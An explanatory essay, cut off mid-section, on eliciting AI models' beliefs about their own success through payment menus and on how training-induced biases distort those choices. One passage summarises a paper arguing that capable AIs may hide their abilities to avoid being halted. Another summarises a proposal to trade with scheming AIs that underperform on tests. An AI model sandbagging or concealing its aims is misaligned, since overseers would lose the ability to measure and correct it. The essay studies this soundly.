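# How post-training distorts AI models' choices between safe payments and attempting tasks

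## What is a choice between a safe payment and a task supposed to reveal?

Suppose a researcher offers an AI model a choice between 70 units of payment for certain and 100 units if the code it writes passes a set of tests, with nothing if the code fails. Taking the guaranteed 70 is the safe option, and trying for the 100 is the attempt option. If the model cares only about the payment, its choice is evidence of how likely it thinks it is to succeed, because the attempt is worth taking only if the odds are good enough. Economists have long used such choices to measure what people believe about uncertain events, including their own performance. Researchers now offer similar choices to language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

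A model's choice between 70 and 100 can reflect habits from its training as well as its belief about whether it will succeed. The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, may instill habits such as eagerness to help or reluctance to overclaim, and these can tip the choice. Anyone who uses these choices to measure belief has to know how much of each choice comes from the model's estimate of success and how much comes from its training.

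### The decision rule

Take a chooser who wants the highest average payment and nothing else. Let S be the safe payment, G the payment for success, L the penalty for failure, and p the chooser's estimate of its probability of success. Over many identical offers the attempt pays, on average,

p × G − (1 − p) × L,

while the safe option always pays S. The attempt is at least as good when the first quantity is no smaller than S. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (G + L) ≥ S + L, so the chooser attempts when

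p ≥ (S + L) / (G + L).

In the coding offer, S is 70, G is 100 and L is 0, so the threshold is 0.70. A chooser that estimates an 80 percent chance of success expects 80 units on average from trying, so it attempts the task. If it estimates 60 percent, it takes the safe 70 units.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models contracts to solve programming tasks. Each contract paid one dollar for success and charged one dollar for failure, and declining it paid nothing. Here S is 0 while G and L are both 1, so the threshold is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1), or 0.50. A larger penalty raises the threshold. If the coding offer carried a penalty of 20 units for failed code, its threshold would rise from 0.70 to 90/120, or 0.75.

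### From one choice to a switching point

A single choice yields only a bound. A model that attempts the task against a safe 70 has shown an estimate of at least 0.70, which could be 0.71 or 0.99. To narrow the range, the researcher keeps the attempt option fixed and raises the safe payment step by step. Economists call such a menu a price list. Part of one looks like this for a model that puts its chances at 64 percent:

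| Safe option | Attempt option | Lowest estimate that justifies attempting | Choice at an estimate of 64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 if the tests pass | 0.50 | Attempt |
| 60 | 100 if the tests pass | 0.60 | Attempt |
| 70 | 100 if the tests pass | 0.70 | Safe |
| 80 | 100 if the tests pass | 0.80 | Safe |

The model stops choosing the attempt when the safe payment reaches 70, which is its switching point. Its estimate must therefore lie between 0.60 and 0.70. A menu with steps of one unit would narrow that range to one percentage point.

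The standard way to give the chooser a reason to answer every row honestly is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which goes back to *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964). *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents it as a list of 2,000 questions, which ask whether the subject would rather have a cheeseburger or one cent, a cheeseburger or two cents, and so on up to 20 dollars. The experimenter draws one question at random and hands over whatever the subject chose on it. To save time, the subject can instead name the amount at which they would switch to the money. The same procedure fits the coding offer if the attempt option replaces the cheeseburger.

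In the version that *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines formally, a buyer reports a value for a product, a random draw sets the price, and the buyer buys the product at that price if the reported value is at least as high. Both versions work because the report decides which option the person gets but does not affect the price.

Suppose a chooser values the attempt at 64 units. If it announces a switching point of 80, the exaggeration matters only when the randomly drawn safe payment falls between 64 and 80. A draw of 75 then leaves it with an attempt worth 64 when it could have had 75 for certain. If it announces 50, a draw of 55 leaves it with 55 when it could have had an attempt worth 64. Every other draw gives the same result as an honest answer, so a false answer can only leave the chooser worse off or no different. This argument assumes what Healy calls monotonicity, that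 the chooser never prefers a random payment that is worse on some draws and better on none. But an attempt is itself a gamble, and some choosers merge it with the random draw into one overall gamble. If their preferences over gambles also depart from standard expected-utility theory, the guarantee of honest answers can fail.

Presentation also matters, at least for people. Healy reports that in an experiment he ran with Brown, subjects did not answer truthfully when all the rows appeared as one list on one screen, but did when each row had its own screen and the order was random. Separate screens are usually impractical with human subjects, but a researcher can easily give a language model each row in a fresh conversation. The model may then switch back and forth between the options, which a list can prevent by enforcing a single switching point, as the web guide *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*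 recommends.

### Paying in probabilities

An honest answer to a price list reveals how much the attempt is worth to the chooser. That equals the estimated probability of success times the prize only if the chooser judges options by their average payment. Many people are risk averse: they prefer a guaranteed payment to a gamble with the same or a higher average. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, shows that the same choice between a fixed 75 dollars and a bet paying 100 can then reflect quite different beliefs. As an extreme example, suppose a chooser values an amount of money by its square root. It values a 64 percent chance of 100 units at 0.64 × 10, or 6.4, which is also how much it values a guaranteed payment of about 41 units. It therefore switches at 41, and the decision rule would put its probability estimate at 0.41 when it is actually 0.64.

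The matching-probabilities method removes the problem by offering the same prize on both sides. One option pays 100 units if the code passes. The other pays 100 units with a stated chance, which rises from 1 to 100 percent down the list. The chooser's attitude to money therefore doesn't affect the choice, and the chooser should switch when the stated chance exceeds its own estimate of the chance that the code passes. The square-root chooser now switches at 64 percent.

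A little algebra shows why honesty is optimal here. Let the chooser report a probability r and let the experimenter draw a number x evenly between 0 and 1. If x is no greater than r, the prize depends on the task; if x is greater, the chooser wins with probability x. Its overall chance of winning is

r × p + (1 − r²) / 2,

and this is highest when r equals p. For a chooser with p at 0.64, an honest report gives a 70.5 percent chance of the prize and a report of 0.80 gives 69.2 percent. An exaggeration of 16 percentage points costs barely more than one point in the chance of winning. The penalty for misreporting is always half the square of the error, so even a faint preference for betting on oneself can move the report a long way.

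The chooser still gains by giving the answer most likely to be right, even though being paid for a confidence report could in principle tempt them to do the task differently. With an honest report, the chance of winning is (1 + p²) / 2, which rises with p. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) relies on this property to argue that the procedure doesn't distort the original decision. Healy stresses that the experimenter must be able to check, before the experiment ends, whether the event happened. Programming tasks with automatic tests easily meet this condition.

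### Training, self-assessment and habit

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, since either could plausibly come next. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant toward answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, such as a point for each program that passes its tests.

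A model's self-assessment is its estimate, before attempting a task, of its probability of success. Its stated confidence is the probability it gives when asked. The two can differ because post-training affects a model's statements about itself as well as its abilities. Calibration is agreement between estimated probabilities and actual success rates. A well-calibrated model succeeds at about 70 percent of the tasks to which it assigns a 70 percent chance of success, and likewise for every other probability. Well-calibrated estimates are not necessarily useful. If a model passes half of all tasks and gives an estimate of 50 percent every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

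A menu aims at the self-assessment, right or wrong. An overconfident model, and Barkan and colleagues found every model they tested to be overconfident, should switch later than its true success rate warrants. That is a mistaken belief showing up correctly in the choices. The harder case is a choice that departs from the model's own estimate because of a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to respond in a certain way, here one that post-training has produced. Four are under suspicion:

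- Eagerness would make a model attempt a task because an assistant's job is to try, which pushes the switching point up.
- Modesty would make it choose as though it were less able than it estimates, which pushes the switching point down.
- Caution would make it avoid the chance of failure or harm, and in its strongest form the model refuses the task at any price.
- Deference would make it pick whichever option the wording of the offer seems to favor, so that the switching point moves when the phrasing changes and the payments do not.

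Each would produce an attempt bias, a pull toward or away from attempting that comes from neither the estimated chance of success nor the payments. Suppose a model estimates a 64 percent chance of success and its eagerness to attempt is worth 10 units to it. It switches at 74, as would an unbiased model that estimates 74 percent, so a single menu isn't enough to tell the two apart.

### Why offer payments to an AI model

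The simplest reason to offer a model this choice is to learn what it can do when its own account may be unreliable. The model may be mistaken about its abilities, or it may have a motive to mislead. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyzes the second possibility. In its model, humans test an AI to decide whether to halt it. The AI compares what it loses by hiding its ability with the expected value of being allowed to continue, given the chance that the tests catch it. If it loses less by hiding than it expects to gain, all highly capable AIs hide, including well-intentioned ones, and the tests no longer reveal capability.

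If a model expects to pass a task 95 percent of the time but takes the safe payment of 70 units to hide its ability, it gives up an average of 25 units. This loss discourages concealment but doesn't rule it out, because a model with enough to gain from looking weak will accept it.

Payments are also part of proposals to trade with AI systems. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers an AI that secretly works against its developers but is too weak to have much chance of taking control. Because an AI cannot sign enforceable contracts, the company would donate to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. In return, the AI might stop underperforming on capability tests, disclose security flaws it has found, or demonstrate that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those its developers intended. The proposal identifies private information as one obstacle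 to a deal, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why wars happen. Each side knows things about its own capabilities and attitude to risk that the other does not, and may gain by misrepresenting them. Capabilities and attitude to risk also jointly determine the switching point in a price list.

### What the inference takes for granted

To read an estimate off a switching point, a researcher has to assume that the model values the payment. Whether language models want anything is an open question, but the estimate only requires that larger payments change what the model does. The early evidence is mixed. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks, in some cases with a donation of up to 4,000 dollars to causes of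 its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, but the money changed its behavior no more than the chance to object directly to Fish did.

The model must also believe the offer. If failure carries no penalty, doubting both payments equally leaves the threshold unchanged, because it reduces the expected value of both options by the same proportion. Uneven doubt distorts the choice. Suppose a model estimates a 90 percent chance of success and fully trusts the safe payment of 70 units, but sees only a three-in-four chance that anyone will pay the 100 units promised for success. It then values the attempt at 67.5 units and turns it down. Models have reason to doubt such offers. Transformer notes that researchers often place them in simulated situations without telling them.

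The model also has to understand what counts as success, what it loses if it fails, and how the random draw picks the row that determines its payment. Healy wrote his guide because experimenters find the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure confusing to explain even to people.

Finally, the choice must depend only on the payments and the chance of success. People already violate this assumption. *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2022) found that subjects under the matching-probabilities method reported beliefs 18 percent higher than their true ones because they liked betting on themselves.

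## Why can a correctly designed menu still mislead?

A menu that rewards honest answers can still mislead a researcher who reads those answers as probabilities of success. An honest answer shows how much the attempt is worth to the chooser, including anything the chooser values besides the payment.

### One switching point, several unknowns

A model that switches at 75 when working code pays 100 units could be any of these:

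| Estimated chance of success | Attitude to risk | Attempt bias | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Neutral | None | 75 |
| 0.60 | Neutral | 15 units toward attempting | 75 |
| 0.90 | Neutral | 15 units away from attempting | 75 |
| 0.866 | Averse (values money by its square root) | None | 75 |

Using finer steps in the menu or repeating it a thousand times would make the 75 more precise. Neither would distinguish these choosers, because the 75 gives only one equation for three unknowns.

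### Where training can act

Post-training could affect the result by changing the model's estimate of its chance of success, the confidence it states, or the rule it uses to turn that estimate into a choice.

If training changes the model's estimate of its chance of success, its self-assessment is still sincere but may be badly calibrated. A model trained mostly on easy programming exercises might overestimate its chance of success on hard ones, and would then switch to the safe payment late. The researcher can check the estimate by letting the model attempt the tasks and counting the successes.

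Changes to a model's stated confidence or its choice rule hide its actual estimate of success. A model that learned to sound modest might estimate a 60 percent chance and report 45. A menu avoids this problem unless the model bases its choice on the stated number, for example by calculating the expected payment from 45 percent instead of 60. A distorted choice rule makes the menu misleading even when the stated confidence is accurate. The model might estimate and report a 60 percent chance but still turn down a safe payment of 70.

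Here is how the possibilities look for a model that estimated 60 percent before the change, with a prize of 100 units:

| What training changed | Estimate | Stated confidence | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 60% | 60 |
| The estimate | 0.75 | 75% | 75 |
| The stated confidence | 0.60 | 75% | 60 |
| The choice rule | 0.60 | 60% | 75 |
| The stated confidence and the choice rule | 0.60 | 75% | 75 |

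The researcher sees only the last two columns. A gap between them shows that something other than the model's estimate is affecting at least one of them, but not what it is. Agreement between them doesn't rule out such an influence, because a model that sincerely expects to succeed 75 percent of the time gives the same two numbers as one that estimates 60 percent but leans toward confidence in both its words and its choices.

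In economics, Benoît and colleagues draw the same distinction for people, describing overconfidence as an error in belief and the desire for control as a preference. Better information about their abilities might change how overconfident people behave, but it is irrelevant to choices people make because they like control. By the same reasoning, telling a model its past success rate should correct a mistaken estimate but leave a distorted choice rule in place.

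### Adding an attempt bias to the decision rule

Let R be the payment for success and p the model's estimate of its chance of success, with no penalty for failure and no risk aversion. Let b be the attempt bias in payment units, positive for a pull toward attempting and negative for a pull away from it. The model attempts the task as long as pR + b is at least as large as the safe payment, so its switching point is

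pR + b.

A researcher who assumes there is no bias divides the switching point by R and gets p + b/R. The error is b/R, which shrinks as the reward grows. With an estimate of 0.60 and a bias of 15 units, the numbers are:

| Payment for success | Switching point | Apparent belief | Switching point of an unbiased model that estimates 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 200 | 135 | 0.675 | 150 |
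| 400 | 255 | about 0.64 | 300 |

At a reward of 100, the two models have the same switching point. Their switching points differ by 15 units at a reward of 200 and by 45 at 400. The biased model's switching point rises by 60 units for each extra 100 units of reward, so the slope is 0.60, which is the model's true estimate. Extending the line back to a reward of zero gives the bias, 15. A penalty for failure also reduces the bias's effect on the apparent belief, which becomes p + b/(R + L), where L is the penalty.

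This method works only if the bias stays fixed as the prize changes. If eagerness is instead worth 15 percent of the prize, the switching points are 75, 150 and 300, the same as those of an unbiased model that estimates its chance of success at 0.75. Varying the prize then can't distinguish the two models.

A model may also follow a fixed rule, such as attempting every programming task it is offered, so that it has no switching point. If the menu's safe payments stop at R, the reward for success, the model attempts the task on every row, and the researcher may conclude that it is certain of success. A row with a safe payment larger than R can reveal this, because no estimate of success justifies an attempt there. Similarly, a model that always takes the safe payment looks certain that it will fail.

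The model's estimate of its chance of success must also stay the same when the reward changes. Harder jobs often pay more, and a model may have learned to treat a large reward as a sign of a difficult task. Suppose an unbiased model estimates its chance at 0.60 when the reward is 100 and 0.50 when it is 200. It switches at safe payments of 60 and 100. A line through those two points has a slope of 0.40 and an intercept of 20, so the researcher would wrongly report an estimate of 0.40 and a bias of 20.

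### Why higher stakes do not reveal risk aversion

Risk aversion can distort the switching point without leaving any sign when the stakes change. A common way to represent it is power utility, in which the chooser values an amount x at x raised to a power a, with a between 0 and 1. Lower values of a mean stronger risk aversion. The chooser switches at the safe payment S where

S^a = p × R^a.

Dividing both sides by R^a and taking the root gives

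S/R = p^(1/a).

The right-hand side does not depend on the reward. If a is one half and p is 0.60, the ratio is 0.36 at every reward, so the model switches at safe payments of 36, 72 and 144 for rewards of 100, 200 and 400. A risk-neutral model that estimates a 36 percent chance of success switches at the same three points. Both models' lines pass through zero, so the test correctly detects no attempt bias, but the slope of the risk-averse model's line is 0.36 even though it estimates a 60 percent chance of success.

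Some other forms of risk aversion vary with the stakes and can look like attempt bias. Suppose a chooser estimates its chance of success at 0.60 and values each additional unit of payment about 1 percent less than the one before. It switches at about 48, 73 and 89 for the same three rewards. Its apparent belief falls from 0.48 to 0.22, much as it would if the effect of a fixed bias were fading. These three switch points lie on a curve, whereas a fixed bias would put them on a straight line. Two rewards would not be enough to reveal the difference, since a straight line passes through any two points.

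To measure risk aversion separately, the researcher needs a gamble that does not depend on the model's performance. A matched lottery pays the same prize with known odds equal to the model's measured success rate. Suppose the model passes 60 percent of tasks of this kind. The researcher runs one menu with the task as the risky option and another with a 60 percent lottery. For a model with a equal to one half, the results depend on what else affects its choices:

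| Payment for success | Lottery at 60% | Task: estimate 0.60, bias of 15 units | Task: estimate 0.70, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 51 | 49 |
| 200 | 72 | 87 | 98 |
| 400 | 144 | 159 | 196 |

The lottery column shows each model's attitude to risk. The biased model values the task at 15 units more than the lottery, whatever the reward. For the overconfident model, this gap grows from 13 units to 52 as the reward rises. The two models would be hard to distinguish at a single reward of 100, so the comparison with the lottery has to be made at several reward levels. Even then, a bias that grows in proportion to the reward would look like overconfidence.

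The matching-probabilities method removes the effect of a model's attitude to money without a separate lottery, but it does not remove attempt bias. Suppose a risk-neutral model estimates its chance of success at 0.60 and has a bias of 15 units toward attempting a task with a prize of 100. It will prefer the task to any lottery for the same prize with odds below 75 percent, so its measured estimate will be 0.75. Researchers have measured a distortion of this kind in people.

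### How much people will give up to bet on themselves

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment that Benoît and colleagues ran with 310 students in Amsterdam and 300 in Munich. The students first tried to reproduce ten strings of numbers that appeared briefly on a screen, and learned how many they got right. They then saw three sample questions from a logic quiz and the median score of previous takers. Before taking the quiz, each student reported their chance of finishing in the top half.

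One group reported under the usual matching-probabilities method. Depending on the report and a random number, a student won a lottery ticket either by finishing in the top half or by a random draw. The ticket had a 30 percent chance of paying 20 euros. The other group faced the same odds, but both routes depended on their own performance. On the random-draw route, these students also needed to have succeeded in a randomly chosen round of the number task. The experimenters gave them a better ticket to make up for the added difficulty. A student who had got 60 percent of the strings right received a ticket with a 50 percent chance of paying, and 60 percent of 50 percent is again 30 percent. A student who cared only about money should therefore have given the same report in either group.

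The experimenters could not compensate students who got fewer than 30 percent of the strings right, because a ticket's chance of paying cannot exceed 100 percent. Following their published plan, they excluded these 74 students from both groups, leaving 536. The average report was 64.21 percent under the usual method and 54.54 percent when both options were bets on oneself.

The 18 percent comes from dividing the first figure by the second, which gives 1.177. In the simple model behind this calculation, μ is a student's true belief, C is the extra value of winning through one's own performance, as a share of the value of the prize money, and N is the pull toward saying something flattering about oneself. The student's best report is μ(1 + C) + N under the usual method and μ + N/(1 + C) under the alternative. The first expression is 1 + C times the second, so the ratio of the average reports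 is also 1 + C, and C can be calculated without observing μ or N.

The same figures show that most of the apparent overconfidence came from something other than belief. Only half the students can finish in the top half, so accurate beliefs should average 50 percent. The usual method gave an average 14.21 points above that. Changing the method removed 9.67 of those points, or 68 percent. According to the working paper, this is a lower bound, because students under either method could still overstate their chances to look good.

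The remedy assumes that people enjoy betting on the number task as much as on the quiz. They may have enjoyed it less, because they had already finished the number task and the experimenters picked the round at random. In that case, the desire to bet on the quiz was even stronger than the 18 percent figure suggests. If they enjoyed it more, the estimate for the quiz is too high. A 2019 draft of the study by Benoît and colleagues also gave smaller figures, 7 and 27 percent instead of 18 and 68. The experimenters later discarded the data from a 2018 run and repeated the experiment, because faulty code had given some subjects no score on the number task and others a wrong one.

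The effect was smaller when the same students estimated their chance of answering particular questions correctly, which is closer to asking a model whether it can complete a task. Their average estimate was 54.2 percent under the usual method and 51.5 percent under the alternative, but they answered only 42.9 percent correctly. The change of method therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent overconfidence, and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The students may have been tired by then, and the prize was different, but the result is still a reason not to treat 18 percent as a general correction.

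### When the measure of belief contains the same bias

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between betting on their own answer to a quiz question and betting on a partner's answer to a different one. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9 percent of choices, but given the beliefs they had reported, they would have maximized their expected earnings by doing so in only 56.4 percent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of the expected earnings from these bets to control the outcome.

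In an experiment described in a 2012 working paper by Owens and colleagues, participants previewed each question for 15 seconds before choosing and estimated the chance that they or their partner would answer it correctly. The choice screen later displayed those estimates without the questions. In a separate condition, 22 participants saw the questions and chose without giving estimates, and they bet on themselves significantly more often. Owens and colleagues suspect that displaying the estimates made people reluctant to choose so openly against them.

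Benoît and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their measure of belief, which was itself a choice between betting on oneself and betting on a random draw. Suppose a participant believes she has a 50 percent chance and her partner 55 percent, and winning through her own answer is worth 18 percent more to her than winning any other way. That extra value raises her reported chance to 59 percent, while she still reports 55 for her partner, so she bets on herself. Her choice agrees with her reports and she appears to be maximizing her earnings, yet she has given up five percentage points in the chance of winning. Benoît and colleagues use this argument to explain why the experiment probably understates the desire for control. A language model can also appear to be maximizing its earnings when it isn't, if the researcher checks its choices against stated confidence that is biased upward in the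 same way.

### A bias that changes with confidence

In the examples so far, b has been the same for every task. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found a preference that changed direction. Their subjects answered 30 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 25 percent, a pure guess, to 100 percent. They then chose between betting on their answer and on a lottery whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence. Twenty-nine subjects were unpaid, and 26 earned $1.50 for each winning bet on ten randomly selected questions.

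The subjects tended to choose the lottery when their confidence was below about 65 percent and their own answer when it was higher, even though their stated confidence alone gave them no reason to prefer either bet. Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people who know a subject can take credit for a correct answer and blame a mistake on bad luck, whereas people who are guessing get little credit for being right and may look ignorant if they are wrong.

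A model that behaved this way would avoid hard tasks more than its estimates warranted and attempt easy ones too readily. Its average bias across all tasks could be close to zero even if most of its individual choices were distorted. But the evidence that the distortion grows steadily with confidence is weaker than this experiment alone suggests. Under the formula from the quiz experiment, the distortion should grow with confidence because the extra value of winning through one's own performance counts only when the person wins. Benoît and colleagues test this prediction in several ways in an online appendix and find only slight support, and one test points in the opposite direction.

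Heath and Tversky matched their lotteries' odds to people's stated confidence, which was too high. The paid subjects were right 47 percent of the time but had an average confidence of 60 percent, so the lotteries usually offered better odds than their answers did. Matching a lottery to actual performance avoids this, but then the person's overconfidence affects the comparison, as in the example of the model that estimated 0.70.

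### Mistaken beliefs can produce the same choices

Overconfidence alone can produce a pattern that looks like eagerness. In *Choosing Complexity*, Gill and Qiao (2026) had 307 students choose between a simpler and a harder task in two rounds. Each task involved typing letters according to a rule for up to a minute. In one pair of tasks, success paid $5 on the simpler task and $9 on the harder one; in the other, it paid $6.50 and $11. Failure always paid $1.

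Gill and Qiao measured overconfidence as the score a student expected on an 11-question reasoning test minus the student's actual score. Among students of equal ability, those who overestimated their score by two questions were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the harder task than those who underestimated it by two. About 75 percent of all decisions maximized the student's expected payment. In every other case, the student chose the harder task when the simpler one had the higher expected payment.

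Those one-sided mistakes could come from overconfidence, enjoyment of a challenge, or both. The experiment did not measure attitudes to risk, and it measured overconfidence on the reasoning test rather than on the tasks. Whether a choice counted as a mistake also depended on estimated success rates, because each student attempted only one task in each pair. In pilot sessions where nobody had a choice, people succeeded at the first pair's simpler task 98.1 percent of the time and at the harder one 51.5 percent of the time, which implies average payments of about $4.92 and $5.12. Because these averages are so close, modest errors in the estimates could change whether many choices count as mistakes. In a July 2026 version by Gill and Qiao, based on the same number of students, about 80 percent chose optimally, and nearly all the mistakes, rather than all of them, favored the harder task.

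### How far the comparison with people goes

The equations apply to language models as well as people, but the bias may have a different cause. People may enjoy control or want credit for their success, while a model may attempt a task because its training rewarded attempts, whether or not it enjoys anything. Suppose its developers gave one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a refusal. Attempting would never score worse than declining, however poor the odds, so training would favor attempting everything. A model that kept this habit when given a menu might choose the task on every row, and no fixed number of payment units could describe that bias.

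Human experiments offer little guidance on how larger rewards would affect such a habit. Benoît and colleagues leave open whether the value of control depends on the size of the prize, because they did not vary the prize within any experiment. A larger prize would reduce the distortion if the value of control is fixed, but would leave it unchanged if that value grows with the prize.

Their remedy could still help. A researcher could have a model choose between two bets on its own performance, so that a general tendency to attempt tasks would favor neither bet. This works only if the tendency is equally strong for both tasks. If training rewarded attempts at programming more than attempts at arithmetic, a choice between a programming task and an arithmetic task would still be biased.

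Reversing the bet is a less promising fix. In a second experiment with 196 students, Benoît and colleagues asked some to bet on finishing in the bottom half. If people had no special feeling about betting on their own failure, this should have removed the inflation, but the implied chance of finishing in the top half was between 66 and 68 percent with either bet. The researchers infer that people dislike being paid for doing badly about as much as they like being paid for doing well, though they accept that this result alone would also fit a group with no desire for control. A model might have no such dislike, but paying it for failure would give it a reason to fail on purpose. The students learned about the bets only after finishing their quiz. A researcher could likewise have a model complete the task before telling it about the bet, but would then be measuring its confidence after the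 attempt.

A model may also have learned the human preference itself before post-training, from written accounts of people betting on themselves despite poor odds. A base model could then show the same preference. A bias toward attempting tasks in a finished assistant is therefore not enough to show that post-training caused it.

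## Do models' choices follow their stated confidence?

A model's stated confidence should predict which tasks it attempts if both come from the same estimate of its chances of success. Two experiments tested this, and their results seem to conflict. Barkan and colleagues found that models accepted coding contracts when their stated confidence was high and declined them when it was low. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models kept answering exam questions even when their stated confidence implied that answering would lose points on average. The experiments used very different penalties and instructions, and their results conflict less where the penalties overlap.

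### Coding contracts for one dollar

Barkan and colleagues first measured stated confidence without offering any contracts. They showed models 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming problems, asked how likely each model was to solve each task in a single attempt, and separately had it write the code. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most generally gave higher estimates to the tasks they could solve. Overconfidence fell steadily from the weakest Claude model to the strongest, but the Llama and GPT families did not show this trend. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in models that had it, because those models could otherwise solve the problem before giving an estimate.

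For the contract experiment, the researchers kept the 271 tasks that every model had solved and the 193 that every model had failed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks that did not fit this pattern. Each series had nine contracts, and the researchers used all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable contracts once. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, so a model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract or by declining every one. A perfect forecaster would accept half and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. This selection left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, which may be the ones where a model has most reason to be unsure.

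For each contract, the model stated its likelihood of success and answered yes or no in a single line. If it accepted, it wrote the code, then saw whether the code had passed and what its total profit was. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them, but it never found out whether it would have succeeded on the contracts it declined.

GPT-4.1's stated confidence and acceptance rate barely changed between the first contract and the ninth, and its profit stayed close to zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profit rose. But its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate and remained far too high, and it got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

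It could still earn more because its estimates already partly separated the contracts it could solve from those it couldn't. Suppose a model accepts only the half of the contracts it is most confident about, and it can solve 65 percent of those. It then earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per contract offered, compared with nothing if it accepts them all. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also raised their profits mainly by declining more. No model lowered its average stated confidence to 50 percent, even though each couldn't solve half of the contracts.

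Sonnet 3.5's choices may still have followed its stated confidence, despite the gap between the two. If a model accepts only contracts that it gives at least an 80 percent chance of success, and a few failures lower many of its estimates from 85 to 75 percent, that ten-point drop will sharply cut its acceptance rate.

A third experiment tracked stated confidence during longer tasks, with no offers to accept or decline. Ten models tried to fix software problems from the SWE-bench Verified collection, using up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after each call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. If choices depend on stated confidence, a model's switching point could therefore change during a task.

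### How Barkan and colleagues infer risk aversion

Barkan and colleagues describe the contract decisions as approximately rational given each model's stated confidence. To test this, they grouped the contracts by the model's profit at the time of the offer, from a loss of $8 to a gain of $8. Within each group, they found the stated confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These thresholds correctly classified nearly all decisions for every model.

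They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model valued money. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If u(w) is the value of having a profit of w dollars and p is the threshold at that profit, then

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 fixes the scale. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 when the model has no profit. The equation becomes 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −4, and losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. If the threshold is also 0.80 at a profit of one dollar, u(2) is 1.25, so the second dollar is worth a quarter as much as the first. Repeating the calculation gives the whole curve. A model that maximized average profit would have a threshold of 0.50 everywhere, and its curve would be a straight line. Barkan and colleagues found that every model was risk-averse at every level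 of profit, though most were less so once they had lost more than two dollars.

A weakness of this argument is that it fits each threshold to the same decisions it then counts as rational. A single threshold can't match hundreds of varied decisions by luck, but some groups contained very few decisions. Only two of the 512 series began with eight solvable tasks, so hardly any contracts could reach a model with a profit of 8 dollars. A high score also means little for a model that rarely declines. If a model accepted 95 percent of contracts regardless of its confidence, a threshold of zero would classify 95 percent of its decisions correctly. The result is more informative for Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half of the later contracts. A stronger test would fit the thresholds on some of the series and use them to predict decisions in the rest.

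Barkan and colleagues also point out that every model's value of money rises with profit, as rationality requires. But their equation guarantees this. It can be rewritten as

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

If one dollar has positive value, any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the next dollar positive value too, so the curve would slope upward even if the thresholds had nothing to do with money.

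A high threshold doesn't have to mean risk aversion either. At a threshold of 0.80, a contract earns 60 cents on average if the stated confidence is accurate. A risk-neutral model with an attempt bias of 60 cents against accepting would have the same threshold. An unbiased, risk-neutral model would too if it stated 80 percent confidence when the estimate guiding its choice was 50 percent. This is plausible because every model overstated its chances. The instructions could also have raised the threshold. They told the model to maximize profit, but also to decline any contract it wasn't confident about and to treat past failures as a reason to be more judicious.

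Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may differ from the "true confidence" behind a decision. They take the close match between stated confidence and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence honestly. But a model that always exaggerated its confidence by the same amount would produce an equally close match.

### Exam questions with penalties of up to 100 points

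Wang and colleagues varied the penalty instead of holding it at one dollar. In their test, RiskEval, a correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. They gave ten models very difficult academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and school math problems from GSM8K.

For a penalty of λ, the decision rule's threshold is λ / (1 + λ), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, about 91 percent for a penalty of 10, and 99 percent for a penalty of 100. Yet abstention hardly increased as the penalty rose, even on the hardest questions. Stated confidence also stayed about the same.

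Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch with policy consistency, the share of a model's decisions that match the best choice given its stated confidence. For example, if a model is 67 percent confident in its answer, answering is consistent when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. At a penalty of 10, answering would lose about 2.6 points on average (0.67 − 0.33 × 10), so the consistent choice would be to abstain.

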